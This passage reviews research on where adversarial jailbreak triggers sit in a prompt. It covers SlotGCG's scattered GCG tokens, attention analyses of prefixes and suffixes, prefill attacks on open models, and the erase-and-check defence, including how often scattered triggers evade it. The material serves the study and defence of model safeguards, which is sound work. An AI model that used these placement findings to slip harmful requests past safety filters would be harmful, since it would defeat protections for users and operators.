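A trigger can be split into several blocks. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) call every gap in a request a slot, including those before the first token and after the last. For each of 50 harmful requests, they inserted five free tokens into one slot at a time and ran 100 steps of GCG on Llama 2-7B. The slot after the last token, where GCG normally puts its suffix, never had the lowest loss.

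When many slots compete, any one of them will seldom win, even if all are equally good. With 15 slots per request, for example, the last slot would be expected to win about three times in 50 by chance. The probability that it would never win is about 3%, so its lack of wins is some evidence that the end is a poor place for such a short trigger. This does not show that one other place is best, because the best slot varied from request to request.

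Running GCG in every slot is too slow to be practical, so Jeong and colleagues estimate the best slots from attention. They put a test token into every slot, run the model once, and measure how strongly the closing template tokens attend to each test token in the upper half of the layers. Slots whose test tokens receive more attention get more of the 20 free tokens, and GCG then optimises all 20 together.

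On 50 requests, this raised GCG's average success rate over six models from 66.7% to 80.0%. Almost all of the gain came from three Llama models, where success rates rose by 20 to 28 points. There was no gain on Mistral or Qwen2.5. The method also cut the average length of successful runs on Llama 2-7B from 138 steps to 41.

Wider reach probably does not explain this. A prefix reaches the most states, yet Eddoubi and colleagues found it no better than a suffix on Llama 2. The studies used different requests and judges, so they are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that spreading the tokens out matters more than starting early. Tokens inside the request separate its words, as in "Name □ a □ French □ river", which may make a harmful request harder for the model to recognise. A version with the same number of tokens in randomly chosen slots would separate this effect from the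 choice of slots, but the main comparison does not include one. Jeong and colleagues did try random slots, and successful runs reached a lower loss than standard GCG, but looking only at successful runs favours the random slots.

### Why late-layer attention misses a prefix

Optimised suffixes receive a lot of attention in the later layers, and their contributions dominate the last positions before the answer. Eddoubi and colleagues checked whether the same is true of successful prefixes. In each layer $\ell$, they averaged the attention that the tokens of the target answer, $O$, pay to a group of input tokens $S$:

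$$s_S^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{|S|\,|O|}\sum_{j\in S}\sum_{i\in O}\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell)}$$

With a suffix, later layers attended more to the trigger, as in earlier studies. With a prefix, most layers attended more to the request than to the trigger, even though the attack had succeeded. Prefixes received more attention in the early layers, but in some models they still received less than the request.

The causal order offers a likely explanation. A prefix can act through the request. In an early layer, the request's tokens attend to the prefix and take up information from it. In a later layer, the answer attends to the request and so receives that information indirectly. Suppose that the answer's direct attention to the prefix is 0.05 and its attention to the request is 0.70, while the request's tokens had paid 0.60 of their attention to the prefix one layer earlier. Ignoring the residual stream and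 the size of the value vectors, the route through the request carries

$$0.70\times0.60=0.42$$

or more than eight times as much as the direct route. The late layer's attention weights show only the 0.05. A suffix has no such route, because the request cannot attend to it.

Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this explanation. Researchers could test it by using an attention knockout to block the request from attending to the prefix, then checking whether the attack still works. Eddoubi and colleagues also analysed only successful attacks, so their results do not show whether early attention differs between successful and failed attacks. They suggest also examining other internal measures, such as the refusal direction.

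The finding is a problem for scores like the one in SlotGCG, which uses attention in the upper half of the layers to choose slots. Jeong and colleagues found that slots with higher scores tended to reach a lower loss. But a slot at the front could have a low score and still be effective by changing how the model processes the request.

### Distance from the answer

A prefix is further from the answer than a suffix, which might weaken its effect. Fort tested this with soft tokens in Pythia-70m. The optimiser controlled the first tokens of the input, and between 1 and 2,000 random tokens separated them from the target text. For each distance, Fort estimated the attack multiplier $\kappa$, the number of output tokens that one soft token controls.

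The multiplier stayed at about 24 up to roughly 100 intervening tokens, then fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. At 2,000 tokens, which almost fills the model's context window, it was still about 8. These values correspond roughly to

$$\kappa(s)\approx\begin{cases}24.3 & s\le 100\\ 24.3-5.4\,\ln(s/100) & s>100\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the number of intervening tokens. Beyond 100 tokens, each doubling of the distance costs about 3.7 output tokens per soft token. At 400 tokens, for example, the formula gives a multiplier of 17.

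The flat part is surprising because every intervening token also takes a share of attention. If 101 tokens had equal scores, each would receive about 1% of a head's attention. But the optimiser can adjust a soft token's key. If this raises the token's score by 5, its weight before normalisation grows by a factor of $e^5\approx148$, and its share of attention rises from about 1% to 60%. A search over real tokens has to find one in the vocabulary with a suitable key, so real triggers may weaken at shorter distances.

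Most chat requests are shorter than 100 tokens, so distance alone probably doesn't explain why prefixes did worse on Mistral. Distance could matter more for a trigger at the beginning of a long document. However, the test used only one very small model and random intervening text. Coherent text that points towards a different answer might weaken the trigger's effect more.

### Text at the start of the answer

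Some services let users write the first words of the model's answer. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares this position with the end of the user's message. It uses the same readable text in both places, an affirmative opening that restates the request and can be written without a gradient search. For "Name a French river", the equivalent would be "A well-known French river is".

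On 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B, the text succeeded in 2% of cases when placed at the end of the message and, according to the paper's detailed results, in 48% when placed at the start of the answer. The effect of position alone is therefore about 46 percentage points, far larger than any difference between prefixes and suffixes in the GCG experiments. The paper instead compares the 2% with 69%, but that figure comes from a version that also replaces the user's question with a neutral instruction.

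On GPT-3.5, text placed at the start of the answer succeeded 2% of the time when the user's question stayed in place and 53% of the time when the neutral instruction replaced it. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to a filter that checks the question.

Words supplied at the start of the answer differ from words at any input position because they come after the closing template tokens. In the river example, the template ends at position 15 and the supplied words begin at position 16, so they cannot change any state in the input, including the one from which the model would have predicted its first word. They replace that prediction, so the model no longer has to choose these words itself. If the model would begin with them in one case out of 1,000 and then complete the answer half the time, supplying them raises the probability of the whole answer from 0.0005 to 0.5. When the same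 words are at the end of the user's message, the model still writes its own opening, which will usually be a refusal.

Wang and colleagues also found that the supplied words received far more attention when placed at the start of the model's answer than at the end of the user's message, in every layer but the first. They suggest that a model finds it harder to go back on its own words than to reject a user's. A simpler contributing factor is that words placed in the answer come directly before the next token, with no template in between. The attention weights are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

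This position also requires different access. A service can stop users from writing the start of the answer, but anyone who runs an open model can write it themselves. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, point out that closed models typically have external defences, while open models must rely mainly on built-in safeguards.

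### What placement costs a defender

For a defender, the important question is how many places a trigger could be in. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which works as follows:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole input.
2. Erase up to $d$ tokens in every way that the assumed placement allows, and run the filter on each shortened version.
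3. Reject the input if the filter flags any version.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request when it appears alone, and an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the defence must reject the input. This holds for any added tokens, including those from future attacks.

The number of versions depends on where the added tokens may stand. For an input of $n=20$ tokens with up to $d=3$ adversarial ones, it is:

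| Possible placement | Number of shortened versions | For $n=20$, $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | $d$ | 3 |
| One block anywhere | $\sum_{j=1}^{d}(n-j+1)$ | $20+19+18=57$ |
| Arbitrary positions | $\sum_{j=1}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$ | $20+190+1{,}140=1{,}350$ |

In each case the filter also checks the input itself. A defender who knows that the trigger is a prefix also needs only three shortened versions, and one who knows only that it is at one end or the other needs six. Uncertainty about the placement increases the number of versions to check, which grows quickly with the length of the trigger. If up to 20 adversarial tokens may be anywhere in a 40-token input, the filter must check about 620 billion versions.

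Kumar and colleagues timed erasure with a small classifier as the filter. Erasing one block of up to 30 tokens from anywhere in the prompt took 0.30 seconds per prompt. Erasing tokens from arbitrary positions took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

More versions also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. Kumar and colleagues saw this with Llama 2 as the filter. Its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when they allowed for a block anywhere in the prompt than when they allowed only for a suffix. Their small classifier, trained on shortened safe prompts, still accepted at least 98% of safe prompts in every mode.

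The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter recognises without a trigger. Llama 2 recognised 92% of harmful requests without a trigger, and the small classifier recognised all 120 in the test set.

### Cheaper checks and scattered triggers

The same paper proposes three faster variants that lack the guarantee. RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. With a 30% sample, it detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes. GradEC uses gradients to choose which tokens to erase. GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful to the filter. Nine rounds were enough to detect over 94% of harmful prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

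GreedyEC does not require the placement to be specified. On a 20-token input, nine rounds take at most $20+19+\dots+12=144$ checks of shortened versions, about a tenth of the 1,350 needed to guarantee detection of three scattered tokens. But Kumar and colleagues tested it only on suffixes.

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens through the prompt, but they included a version of erase-and-check for this case to prepare for future attacks. SlotGCG is such an attack, and Jeong and colleagues tested it against erase-and-check. When the defence assumed a suffix, GCG never succeeded and SlotGCG succeeded in 52% of cases. When the defence allowed for arbitrary positions, GCG succeeded in 24% of cases and SlotGCG in 70%.

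This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers only triggers of up to $d$ tokens. SlotGCG scatters 20 tokens, far more than the defence can erase at arbitrary positions in a reasonable time. But the scattered tokens are still detectably unusual, and a filter that rejects high-perplexity text stopped both attacks completely.

### Why wider reach does not guarantee success

A prefix can change more states than a suffix, but both placements allow the same number of triggers, $V^k$ for $k$ free positions and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Each placement can therefore produce at most $V^k$ different states at the last template token. Neither set of states contains the other, so the best prefix for a given target may be better or worse than the best suffix. A suffix also has the advantage that its keys and values can depend on the request.

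Every imposed token after a prefix competes with it for attention and supplies information that may counteract it. A prefix can alter the hidden states at a harmful request's tokens, but it can't change their embeddings, and later layers can still use what remains of the original meaning. A large change in these states may therefore have only a small effect on the answer.

The search may also be harder for prefixes. Swapping one prefix token changes the states at all later positions, including the whole request, and these changes interact in the following layers. The gradient's estimate of a swap's effect is already poor for suffixes and could be even less reliable for prefixes. None of these experiments measured this directly.

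A suffix search needs less computation per candidate than a prefix search. It can compute the states on the request once and reuse them, because changing the suffix doesn't affect them. With a 500-token request, a 20-token suffix and five closing template tokens, each candidate requires new states at only 25 positions. A 20-token prefix would require new states at all 525. With a fixed amount of computation, a prefix search can therefore test far fewer candidates on long inputs.

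The lower success rate of prefixes on Mistral could thus mean that good prefixes are rarer or that GCG is worse at finding them. Running the prefix search for many more steps would help distinguish the two. If the gap closed, the cause would be the search, but if it remained, either explanation would still be possible, because a better search method might find prefixes that GCG misses.
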